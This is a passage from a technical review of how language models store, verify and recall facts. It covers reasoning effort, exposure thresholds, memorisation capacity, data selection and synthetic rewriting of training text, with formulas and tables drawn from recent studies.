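The wording of the question, by contrast, made no detectable difference. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's phrasing with more conversational versions in 104 statistical tests, and none showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. These tests covered only questions put to a finished model, so wording may still matter in the training text.

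### Ranking answers by the model's internal state

Completing a passage still requires the model to produce the answer. The classifier in *Inside-Out*, mentioned earlier, looks for stored facts without requiring that. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact by how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. For a question *q*, they pair every correct answer *a* with every plausible wrong answer *ã* and compute

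$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbb{I}\left[S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde a)\right]$$

Here Ω is the set of pairs and *S* is the score. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so *K* is the share of pairs ranked correctly.

In the Volvo B58 example, where Gemma 2 9B named BMW as the bus's maker, pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them puts three pairs in the right order, so *K* is 0.375. Ranking them by the probability of "True" when the model judges each answer puts five in the right order, and ranking them with the classifier on the model's activations does so for all eight.

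The researchers call knowledge *hidden* when an internal score such as the classifier's gives a higher *K* than any external score, meaning one based on the model's output probabilities. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. The internal score gave a higher *K* for every combination of model and relation, by 40% on average relative to the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge depends heavily on the model.

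On 9% of questions, the classifier's top-ranked answer was one the model never sampled. The figure drops to 7.2% if it includes only questions where every sampled answer was wrong and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Sampling more answers is not a practical way to get the model to produce the facts these questions ask for.

How much weight these figures can bear depends on what the definition assumes:

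- **Ranking is enough.** The model need not produce the answer, or even accept it when asked.
- **The sampled wrong answers stand in for all plausible ones.** A wrong answer that the model never sampled might have scored higher than the correct one.
- **The classifier reads knowledge from the model and does not add its own.** To guard against this, the researchers kept the test questions out of its training data.
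- **One wording is representative.** The definition averages over all paraphrases of a question, but the experiment used one.
- **A fact can be known in isolation.** Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France also knows that it is in France, but the definition does not check this.

Whether a fact counts as "hidden" also depends on which external scores the researchers tried. They used the probability of generating an answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True". A better prompt might bring out some of the same facts. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may seem hidden because the question differs too much from the training text. For a trainer, the passage test is usually more useful, since it needs no access to activations and shows that the model can produce the answer under some conditions.

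### What thinking adds

Reasoning before answering might help a model recall a stored fact, even when the question has no steps to work through, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" In models trained to think, Calderon and colleagues found that turning thinking on recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but did not recall without thinking, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the difference between them from 9 points to 2.

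Thinking made the models trained to do it more consistently correct. If it had only made their answers more varied, so that one was more likely to be right by luck, they would have become less consistent. That did happen with the Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step. They became more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right every time. A prompt may therefore be a poor substitute for training, although the model families also differ in other ways.

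In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 100 answers per question from models whose thinking can be switched on or off. Thinking raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer for every model and dataset, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Their experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash point to two mechanisms behind this increase.

The first is extra computation. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2%. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the gain came partly from the added length and not only from turning thinking on. The benefit peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined, and filler never improved accuracy as much as real reasoning did.

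The second is *factual priming*, in which recalling related facts helps the model recall the answer. Without thinking, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth right. The researchers then turned thinking off and gave the model the facts from its reasoning, with any statement of the answer removed. It again answered correctly, while meaningless text of similar length did not help. On both datasets, short lists of such facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

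Priming can also mislead. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41% of answers were right when every checkable fact in the reasoning was true, and 26% when at least one was false. Part of that difference arises because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained among answers to the same question.

### Why more reasoning effort did not help

Davidson and colleagues seem to contradict this. Raising reasoning effort from low to medium changed generation accuracy by no more than a point for any model. They conclude that more effort is not a viable way to improve factual generation.

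The two results may differ because Calderon and colleagues compared thinking off with thinking on, whereas Davidson and colleagues had no condition with thinking off. If most of the benefit comes from the first stretch of reasoning, that would explain both results.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) provide the best test of this in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, because they varied reasoning effort on ordinary factual questions. Across 14 reasoning models and three benchmarks, more reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy for most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used over eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. The researchers add that thinking can still beat not thinking, but the gains level off as models reason more.

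One of their benchmarks was SimpleQA, the source of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified, and both studies included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. So for the same two models and largely the same kind of question, turning thinking on helped, but extending it soon stopped helping. Raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved accuracy by more than 6%, probably because the lower limit cut the reasoning short. Doubling the limit from there added nothing. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that covers many kinds of task, extra thinking helped least on items that depend on knowledge and retrieval.

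The kind of fact could matter as well. Davidson and colleagues asked about index values, basketball scores and lottery numbers. Listing kings in order can help a model recall the next one, but a winning lottery number has no related facts that would help in this way. Many of these numbers may also be missing from the models. After correction for guessing, GPT 5.4 could verify hardly more of them on average than it could produce, so reasoning would have few stored facts to recover.

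There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this. Filler text helped even though it contained no related facts, and in one example it enabled Gemini 2.5 Flash to recall a year, which is also an isolated number. The results for each effort level are averages over the three datasets, so a three-point gain on basketball alone would have raised the average by only one point.

The different comparisons are enough to explain the studies' disagreement, because the flattening also appears on ordinary factual questions. The kind of fact may also contribute, but the evidence for that is indirect. Settling this would require asking both kinds of question with thinking off, at low effort and at medium effort, which none of these studies did.

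### What reasoning does to the gap

Raising effort from low to medium widened the gap for the largest models that Davidson and colleagues tested. It grew from 28 points to 30 for GPT 5.4 and from 18 to 21 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. After correcting for guessing, the increase was larger, from about 1 point to 6 for GPT 5.4 and from 0 to 6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models became somewhat better at verification but not at generation.

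GPT 5.4 accepted 90% of correct answers instead of 82%, but rejected 61% of wrong ones instead of 64%, so its affirmation bias rose from 18 points to 29. Gemini 3.1 Pro's bias stayed close to zero.

More effort can also make models too willing to commit to an answer during generation. On SimpleQA, Zhao and colleagues found that 95% of the new wrong answers gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, gave at higher effort were to questions it had declined at lower effort. It sometimes proposed a tentative answer and then invented details to support it. GPT 5.4's growing readiness to accept candidate answers may have a similar cause, but neither study tested that.

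Switching thinking on is more promising because it clearly improves generation. But neither Calderon and colleagues nor *Thinking to Recall* measured yes-or-no verification, so their results don't show whether the gap narrows.

### From diagnosis to remedy

Thinking makes every answer slower and more expensive, so a trainer may prefer to improve recall itself. Reinforcement learning can do this by rewarding the model for answers that match a reference. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, argue that reasoning models don't by default reason about trivia as well as they could, and that this kind of training can improve their reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning can make a rare correct answer reliable without adding new knowledge.

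This works only if the model sometimes produces the right answer, since otherwise there is nothing to reward. At first, then, it won't work for answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples. Thinking may help with some of these, because it increases the number of questions with at least one correct sample. The trainer has to supply the remaining answers in the training data.

Before any of this, it helps to put a few worked examples in the prompt to rule out a formatting problem like the one in Chen and colleagues' medical model.

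The table matches test results to remedies. Only the first step, adding exposure, has direct evidence on both generation and verification. The evidence for the recall remedies comes mainly from measurements of generation.

| Test result | Likely cause | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt fix the answer | Wrong format | Correct the prompt, the answer format or the grading |
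| Fails to complete the training passage; verification near chance | Missing fact | Add the fact, or increase its exposure |
| Fails to complete the passage; verification well above chance across similar facts | Partly learned facts | Increase exposure |
| Completes the passage; answers direct questions but not reverse ones | Recall tied to one direction | Add training text in the other direction |
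| Completes the passage; answers only with thinking | Stored fact, weak recall | Switch thinking on, or train recall |
| Completes the passage; answers correctly in only a few samples | Stored fact, weak recall | Reinforce the correct answers |
| Completes the passage; never answers correctly, even with thinking | Stored fact, out of reach | Train on the fact in more varied forms, including questions |

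## Decide which facts to include and how often

The direct evidence for adding exposure comes from the acquisition phase of the experiment with invented facts. Each fact had ten training sentences, so one pass through the data, or *epoch*, gave it ten exposures. Davidson and colleagues tested both abilities after every epoch.

Verification improved before generation in all eight models, which opened a gap. The gap then narrowed as generation caught up, and this took fewer epochs in the larger models. The exception was Phi-4 Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, which still had a gap when training ended. Verification improved first in nearly every subject category, so this order does not come from averaging easy subjects with hard ones.

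Training loss, the prediction error that training reduces, can fall steadily while the gap opens, peaks and closes. Stopping when the loss levels off may therefore leave a model that can verify the facts but not yet produce them. It is safer to test a sample of facts at each checkpoint and use the generation rate to decide when to stop.

If a gap persists after many epochs, other training settings are worth trying before more copies of the facts, because a lack of repetition isn't always the problem. Davidson and colleagues had to tune the learning rate and batch size for each model, and settings that suited one model did not always suit another of the same size. Small batches with more steps worked better than large ones. The researchers suggest that the Phi-4 models tolerate large batches and high learning rates poorly because so much of their pretraining data was synthetic. That might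 explain Phi-4 Mini's lasting gap, although they did not test it.

### Three levels of exposure

These results suggest that each fact has two exposure thresholds, one for verifying it and a higher one for generating it. The two thresholds define three regimes. The gaps in the table hold if the test is balanced and the model guesses about anything it has not learned.

| Exposure | Generation | Verification | Raw gap | Gap corrected for guessing |
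|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below both thresholds | Near zero | Near chance | About 50 points | About zero |
| Between the thresholds | Low | Above chance | Above 50 points at first | Wide |
| Above both thresholds | High | High | Small | Small |

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same regimes in commercial models. They could not count exposures, so they used differences in coverage instead. Many outlets report the closing value of the S&P 500, fewer report an ordinary basketball game, and hardly anyone writes about a lottery draw a week later. Coverage also grew between 2002 and 2024 as the web expanded.

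The regimes appeared in the expected order: older events tended to fall in the first two and recent ones in the third. The change came earlier for the better-covered datasets. Lottery numbers did not fully reach the third regime in any year, and the Gemini 3 models produced almost no correct numbers from before 2010. GPT 5.4 Mini followed roughly the same course as GPT 5.4 but with a delay, as expected if smaller models need more exposure.

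These datasets differ in how many numbers each answer contains, as well as in coverage. A lottery answer has six numbers, a basketball answer has two scores and an index answer has one value. More numbers give a model more chances to make a mistake, which raises the generation threshold at any level of coverage. Within one dataset, the number of values per answer stays the same from year to year, so the trend over time is better evidence than the ranking of the three datasets.

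Models with public training data allow a more direct check, though only of generation. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often an entity appears in the training data with how accurately a model answers questions about it. In Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose with the logarithm of frequency. Accuracy correlated more strongly with the number of times the entity was mentioned under any name than with the number of mentions under the name used in the question. A trainer counting exposures to a company should therefore include mentions of its abbreviations and former names as well as its current full name.

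### How many facts a model can hold

With 150 facts, a trainer can simply repeat everything until the model learns it. With millions, the facts may not all fit. Researchers measure this limit in bits. An answer that could equally well be any of eight options takes three bits to store, because log₂ 8 = 3, and one that the model can work out from what it already knows takes almost none. If a fact takes *b* bits and a model with *P* parameters can store *c* bits in each, it can hold at most

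$$N_{\max} = \frac{cP}{b}$$

facts.

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of *c*, based on models trained on invented biographies. Each biography contained about 47.6 bits, excluding the person's name. Models stored about one bit per parameter after 100 exposures to each biography and about two bits after 1,000.

At one bit per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters could store about 84 million such biographies if it stored nothing else. Davidson and colleagues used only 150 invented facts, so limited capacity probably doesn't explain why Phi-4 Mini's generation-verification gap persisted.

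Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorise them. The amount memorised rose with dataset size and then levelled off. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so doubling the memory used per parameter makes room for few extra facts.

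Pretraining data usually exceed any of these limits. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can memorise 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of the size of its training data. The real mismatch is smaller because text is repetitive and compressible, but the model still can't store most of the detail. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that once a model's capacity was full, it memorised less about individual examples and learned more general patterns.

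Repeating facts in training does not remove the limit on how many a model can memorise. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 44 and 69 million parameters on facts about companies. When there were more facts than a model could hold, even 3,000 epochs did not bring the share it memorised above 95%.

### A challenge to the linear estimate

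All of these estimates imply that twice as many facts need about twice as many parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. They looked for the smallest one-layer model that could perfectly memorise sets of 45 to 49,920 random fact triplets. The model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They argue that earlier studies found worse scaling because of too little training and too little tuning of settings.

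The logarithmic result concerns width, so it doesn't mean that a language model can hold exponentially more facts than people thought. Every entity in the experiment had its own token, and each token has its own row of parameters in an embedding table, so the table grew with the number of facts. A counting argument suggests that this table must hold much of the information. Random facts cannot be compressed, so storing *N* of them takes a number of bits at least proportional to *N*. The parameters outside the table grew only with the square of log *N*, which is far too few for large *N*. An ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary, so it does not gain a new row for each new person or company.

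The training also differed from pretraining because each fact could appear up to 40,000 times. One or two bits per parameter remains a more cautious assumption for planning a real dataset.

Two of the findings are still useful. First, a low memorisation rate does not prove that a model is full, because poor tuning can also lower the rate. Second, facts that follow from one another take less room. If a relation is symmetric, such as "is married to", the models could use one direction to save space on the other. A budget should therefore count independent facts rather than sentences.

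These capacity studies show how much a model can store or complete. None of them measured verification, so their relevance to the gap is an inference.

### Competition with the rest of the training data

Suppose a trainer wants to add 320,000 biographies of the kind Allen-Zhu and Li used, which contain about 15 million bits. At one bit per parameter, a model with 110 million parameters could store them in about a seventh of its capacity. But it may learn hardly any of them if they are a small part of a large web dataset.

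The reason is that training minimises the loss on the whole mixture. A model with limited capacity faces something like a knapsack problem, in which a traveller has to choose the most valuable items that fit in a bag. Let *p* be the share of training passages that state a particular fact. If the model stores the fact's *b* bits, it saves *b* bits of loss each time one of those passages comes up. This lowers its average loss by *pb*, or *p* for each bit of capacity. The same capacity could go towards predicting the other text better. Let *r* be the share of all the factual passages together, and *L(m)* the average loss on the other text when the model spends *m* bits on it. Storing the fact then pays only if

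$$p > (1-r)\,\left|L'(m)\right|$$

where *L′(m)* is the change in that loss from one more bit. If all *N* facts are equally common, *p* is *r/N*, and they all reach the threshold together. A small increase in the share of factual text can then take a model from learning almost none of the facts to learning many of them.

The total number of exposures does not appear in this condition. Training for longer multiplies the count of every passage by the same factor and leaves *p* unchanged, so a model could see each biography thousands of times in a long run and still learn very few of them. Exposure still matters because a model cannot learn a fact from two or three sightings, even when learning it would help, so a trainer needs to track both the count and the share.

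This also explains why exposure counts from a small fine-tuning experiment don't carry over to pretraining. In the acquisition phase, each invented fact made up 1/150 of the training data. In a web-scale mixture, the same fact with the same number of exposures might make up less than a billionth.

Larger models have a lower threshold because each additional bit of capacity used for general text reduces the loss on that text less than the one before. If that loss falls as a power law, with *L(m)* proportional to *m*<sup>−α</sup> apart from a constant, the threshold falls in proportion to *m*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>. With α = 0.3, doubling the capacity would cut the threshold by a factor of about 2.5. A mixture that works for a large model can fail for a small one, so a pilot run should use a model of the intended size.

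The argument describes a model that minimises its loss perfectly, which real training only approximates, so it is more useful for predicting which changes will help than for calculating the threshold. To find the threshold, a trainer can add a few hundred invented facts to the actual training mixture, repeat different groups of them at different rates, and plot generation, acceptance and rejection against exposure for each group.

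### Showing fewer facts more often

A trainer can make each fact more frequent by dropping some of the facts and keeping their total share of the mixture fixed. Increasing that share would also make them more frequent, but would leave less room for other data. For example, a mixture that shows each of 320,000 biographies about 100 times contains about 32 million biography passages. If the trainer keeps a random quarter of the biographies, or 80,000, and the same number of passages, each remaining biography appears about 400 times and its share of the mixture also quadruples.

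Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the model was learning before. Let *a(e)* be the fraction of the included facts that a model can generate when each has *e* exposures. If the trainer keeps a fraction *s* of the facts, the model ends up generating more of them in total only if

$$s \cdot a(e/s) > a(e)$$

Keeping a quarter of the facts raises the total the model can generate only if its generation rate more than quadruples. If the model could generate 5% of the 320,000 biographies, or 16,000, it would have to generate more than 20% of the 80,000 kept. If it could already generate over 25% of the full set, keeping a quarter can only reduce the total. Dropping facts therefore helps when most of them are stuck below the generation threshold, but lowers the total when most have passed it.

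Shortening the text also lets each fact appear more often. If a biography takes 60 tokens and a bare list of the same facts takes 20, the list can appear three times in the same number of tokens as one biography. The list should supplement the full sentences, not replace them, because models recall facts better when the training data states them in varied wording. A trainer can also order the data so that exposure is concentrated on a few entities at the start of training.

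### Choosing facts by their training loss

A random quarter is simple to draw, but it wastes space on facts the model would have learned anyway and on some it will never learn. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) uses training loss to choose facts instead. It first shows that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model's accuracy drops below what its capacity would allow. The drop is larger when some facts are much more common than others, as they are in natural text.

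*Cram Less to Fit More* describes a method that limits the number of facts in the training data and evens out how often the remaining ones appear. It uses loss to identify and leave out facts that take up space without being learnable, and gives more weight to rarer facts that the model can learn. On partly synthetic data, this raised accuracy to the capacity limit. GPT2-Small (110 million parameters), pretrained on annotated Wikipedia text, memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities with selection as with standard training, and matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on all the data. According to the paper's summary for general readers, the model's general language ability did not suffer.

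The benefit of evening out frequencies is easier to see with numbers. Suppose the 32 million biography passages follow a common power law, in which the second most frequent biography appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The average is still 100 appearances, but the distribution is very uneven:

| | Natural frequencies | Capped at about 1,000, with the excess shared out |
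|---|---|---|
| Most frequent biography | 2.4 million | About 1,000 |
| Middle biography | 15 | 71 |
| Least frequent biography | 8 | 64 |

Before the cap, the most frequent 1% of biographies take up 65% of the passages, and fewer than 8% appear at least 100 times. The cap frees nearly 18 million passages, enough to give each of the other biographies about 56 more.

However, showing facts more evenly can backfire if there are too many of them. If the generation threshold in this mixture is 200 appearances, about 12,000 biographies pass it under the natural distribution and about 17,000 under the capped one. If all 320,000 biographies were shown equally often, each would appear only 100 times, and the model might learn none of them. With only 80,000 biographies, each would appear 400 times and all would pass the threshold. The trainer should therefore estimate how many facts the model can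 learn before deciding how evenly to show them.

Skewed data does the most damage when training is too short to teach the rare facts. Basareh and colleagues found similar scaling for power-law and uniform frequencies, but they trained for long enough to teach them. Even the rarest fact appeared in every batch, so it could reach 40,000 exposures.

Choosing facts by training loss is compatible with Davidson and colleagues' finding that loss does not reveal the gap. A fact whose loss stays high while the loss on other facts falls is probably not being learned, and that comparison doesn't require knowing the exact loss at which a model becomes able to verify or generate a fact. However, loss can also be high for reasons unrelated to facts. Many continuations are acceptable after "She was known for her", so a model can predict the next word badly without lacking any knowledge. The loss on the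 answer itself is therefore more useful than the loss on the whole sentence.

Selecting facts by learnability can also leave out useful ones. A product's current dosage limit may be rare in the training text and hard to learn, but it is more useful to a medical assistant than a minor actor's birthplace. Trainers can reserve places for such facts before selecting the rest and ensure that they appear often enough to be learned.

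### What happens to the facts left out

Ye and colleagues measured how many facts a model could produce but not how many it could verify. Still, it is reasonable to infer that the gap narrows for the facts that remain in the data. Selection gives more exposure to the facts that need it, and more exposure closed the gap for nearly every model in the acquisition phase.

Dropping a fact, by contrast, closes its corrected gap because the model can then neither generate nor verify it, which could make pruning look better than it is. The invented figures below, in percentages or percentage points, illustrate this for a case where most of the full list of biographies falls between the two thresholds.

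| | Generation | Verification | Verified without guessing | Raw gap | Gap corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts included | 10 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Random quarter kept: the kept facts | 88 | 94 | 88 | 6 | 0 |
| Random quarter kept: the dropped facts | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Random quarter kept: the full list | 22 | 61 | 22 | 39 | 0 |

Pruning more than doubles the number of facts the model can produce and removes the corrected gap, but the share of facts it can verify without guessing falls from 60% to 22%. That may be acceptable for an assistant that answers open questions, but it would be a bad trade for one that checks documents written by other people.

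Davidson and colleagues' thresholds suggest that loss-based selection could remove facts a model would otherwise be able to verify, because the facts a model can verify but not generate are those with moderate exposure. Nobody seems to have tested how often this happens. The model loses little verification ability if the method mainly drops facts below both thresholds, but it could lose a lot if the method drops facts between them. Loss alone might not distinguish the two cases. An evaluation of a pruned dataset should therefore use the original list of facts, including those the trainer removed, and report results for the removed facts separately.

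A trainer can also decide in advance whether the model needs to generate each fact or only verify it. Facts that users will ask for need to appear in training often enough for the model to generate them. Other facts may need to appear only often enough for the model to notice an error, and a gap on those is acceptable when the training budget is limited.

### Small and distilled models

A small model has less capacity and, by the knapsack argument, a higher threshold for each fact. Consistent with this, Davidson and colleagues found that the raw gap in commercial models grew as the models got smaller, from 28 to 33 to 39 points for GPT 5.4 and from 18 to 20 to 31 points for Gemini 3. They attribute the increase to distillation.

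As with the models discussed earlier, the increase mostly disappears after correction for guessing. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest, has the widest raw gap, but it judged 39% of candidates correctly, which is below chance. Gemini 3 Flash, the middle Gemini model, has a corrected gap of only 2 points.

The experiment with invented facts also gives some reason to doubt that distillation itself causes the gap. Phi-4 Mini, the one model whose gap stayed open, was trained without distillation, while Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B were trained with it. But the three models differ in many other ways, so the result is not conclusive. Settling the question would require comparing two models of the same size, trained on the same facts, with and without a larger model's outputs.

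Smaller models seldom produced a correct answer that the largest model in their family had missed. Such answers made up about 7% of the correct answers from GPT 5.4 Mini, 6% of those from Gemini 3 Flash and 1% of those from the smallest Gemini model. If the larger model lacks a fact, someone training a small model should add it directly to the training data rather than expect distillation to supply it.

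The ability to reject wrong answers also fell faster than the ability to accept correct ones. Gemini 3 Flash accepted more correct answers than the largest Gemini model (89% against 82%) but rejected fewer wrong ones (75% against 83%). A distilled model can therefore seem to have kept its knowledge if the test contains only correct answers.

A small model needs a shorter list of facts, with more exposure to each. Gemma 3 1B, which failed to encode 85% of the WikiProfile facts, probably needs a different list from a much larger model, not just more epochs on the same one. When asked about facts left off its list, the model can decline to answer or look them up in an external source. Davidson and colleagues point out that looking a fact up still requires verification, because the model has to choose among the answers it retrieves.

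## Write each fact in several forms

Repeating a fact more often in training may not be enough if the wording never changes. A model can be trained on one sentence a thousand times, reproduce it perfectly and still fail to answer a simple question about it.

Suppose a biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, always in that order. When the model predicts the employer, it has already read everything before it, so training teaches

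$$P(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, major})$$

To answer a question such as "Who does Anya Forger work for?", a model must predict the employer from the name alone, *P*(employer | name). If her biography is always written the same way, the model can learn to predict the employer from the other details without linking it to her name.

An earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) tested this on 100,000 invented people with six attributes each. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on the biographies and fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people. They then asked the models the same kinds of questions about the other half and counted only exact matches as correct.

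| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard sentence order | 9.7 |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4 |
| One wording, in five different orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41 |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6 |

The training settings were the same in each case, so the improvement came from variety, not longer training. With only one biography per person, the models predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy but could rarely answer questions about those attributes. By the passage test described earlier, they had encoded the facts but could not recall them. A larger model and 1,350 exposures per person did not help. The exception was the birth date, which always came straight after the name. The models got it right 33% of the time.

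Allen-Zhu and Li also trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to find where in the text each attribute became predictable. With one biography per person, the classifiers could barely predict the employer (2% accuracy) until the word just before it. With five shuffled versions, they could predict it almost perfectly before the model had read any of the other attributes.

These tests measured only generation, so they do not show whether varied wording narrows the gap. A verification query names both the person and the employer, which may help a model when its link from the name to the employer is weak. If so, varied wording should improve generation more than verification and so narrow the gap.

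### Rewriting only some of the facts

A trainer may not need to write every fact in several forms. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, to the training data. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10% to 76.3%.

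General text did not have this effect, so the rewritten examples need to resemble the rest of the data. For a company's records, this suggests rewriting the most important documents and a sample of every other type.

Mixing questions into pretraining also helped. When the data included questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. However, questions made up 80% of the entries, far more than in ordinary pretraining data, and a higher share worked better. Adding the questions only after pretraining gave the 9.7% accuracy in the table.

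### Rewriting real documents

Real documents are harder to vary than six-sentence biographies, and paraphrasing them soon produces near-copies. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) describes EntiGraph, a method that varies the content as well as the wording. A language model lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes passages about how pairs and groups of three of them are related.

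EntiGraph used GPT-4 Turbo to turn 265 articles and short books (1.3 million tokens) into 455 million tokens of new text. After training on this text, Llama 3 8B answered 56.2% of four-choice questions about the documents correctly, up from 39.5%. Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse, and training on paraphrases raised accuracy more slowly than training on EntiGraph's text. Without any of this extra training, the model reached 60.4% when it could look up passages, so EntiGraph gave about 80% of the accuracy gain from retrieval.

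Yang and colleagues explain part of the improvement with a simple model. If a document links A to B and B to C, EntiGraph can write out the link from A to C, which the language model might not infer. The rewriting can therefore add only what follows from the source, and some of the improvement may come from better inference, which matters less for single facts.

In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) let the model choose how to vary the text. For each document, the model proposes study strategies, such as a timeline, a quiz or an analogy, and writes a new text for each. To compare this with simpler methods, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles that answer 3,449 questions from SimpleQA, with about 4 billion words of training text per method.

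| Training text | Correct open answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 |
| Active Reading, with the type of test described | 66.3 |
| None, but with the articles in the prompt | 65.9 |

Active Reading taught more than generated questions and answers, even though those covered the most answers in a sample of 100 questions. The Active Reading texts overlapped less in wording, which suggests that variety was responsible, although the researchers did not test its effect separately.

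The method was less effective on a much larger set of facts, so the result for the small set of articles does not predict the result for a large one. When Lin and colleagues applied it to 6 million Wikipedia articles, producing a trillion tokens, the resulting 8B model scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA, compared with 7.3% for the original model and 17.1% for Llama 3.1 405B.

### Choosing the facts before rewriting

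A model that rewrites a whole document also decides which facts to keep, and it tends to drop minor names, table rows and exact dates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, therefore extract the facts first. Their method has three steps:

1. A model extracts single facts from the text, tables and lists of each article.
2. The same model checks each fact against the source passage.
3. It writes summaries, paraphrases, continuations and questions that have to include the chosen fact.

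AFCS extracted 313 million facts from 6.7 million Wikipedia articles and used them to write new text. In a sample, the new text contained 85% of the source facts, compared with 73% for WRAP and 77% for Nemotron-CC, two existing methods that rewrite passages without choosing facts first. The difference was largest for articles with at least 100 facts, where AFCS kept 83% of the facts and WRAP kept 61%.

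Coverage seems to matter more here than it did for Active Reading, probably because Wang and colleagues generated only about 3,000 tokens per article. Dozens of rewrites of a document will eventually include most of its facts, but if there are only a few rewrites, the trainer has to make sure they include the important ones.

After 20 billion tokens of further training, OLMo-3-7B's accuracy on open questions rose from 23.1% to 29.8% on PopQA, a benchmark with many little-known subjects. With WRAP, it reached 25.7%. The gains were on less popular subjects. Accuracy rose from 11.6% to 20.6% for subjects with 100 to 1,000 monthly page views, but fell slightly for the most popular, from 50.6% to 49.9%. A 32-billion-parameter model improved by a similar amount overall, from 29.2% to 37.2%.

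Wang and colleagues also tested the trade-off between the number of facts and the exposure each one gets. When they trained only on questions, with the same training budget, PopQA accuracy was 27% with several questions per fact and 25.7% with one. Accuracy fell to 24.8% when they kept half of the facts and wrote more questions about each, so showing fewer facts more often did not help on this dataset. The full mix of formats reached 29.8%, higher than questions alone.

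### Combining questions with documents

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) disagree with Lin and colleagues about which kind of text works better. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, an 8B model that wrote its own training data learned more from questions than from Active Reading documents. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because the answers included a short explanation, and found that answers without one worked poorly. The tests also differed, since Han and colleagues used mostly multiple-choice questions.

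They got their best results by combining the two in equal parts. On the same 265 documents that Yang and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 8B reached 67% after training on 700 million tokens, compared with 65.3% for the untrained model with retrieval. Asking the writing model to focus each document on a particular question raised this to 68.2%. But in Lin and colleagues' experiment, adding paraphrases and questions to Active Reading gained less than half a point. Active Reading may already have included enough questions, because quizzes were among the strategies the model proposed.

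Training on questions seems to teach a general skill as well as particular facts. Han and colleagues found that adding questions about medical records to documents about fictional stories improved accuracy on the stories, though questions about the stories themselves helped more. This fits the celebrity result, where practice with one group of people improved recall of facts about another.

Rewritten text also needs to name its subject. "Revenue rose by 4%" is useless without the company and year. Han and colleagues got lower accuracy when they left out details such as the document's title, and replacing pronouns with full names helped in the biography experiment.

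### The reversal curse

Even many paraphrases may leave a fact hard to recall if they all put the two names in the same order. The result is the reversal curse, mentioned earlier: a model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when asked about B. The joint probability of two names can be split in either order:

$$P(A, B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$$

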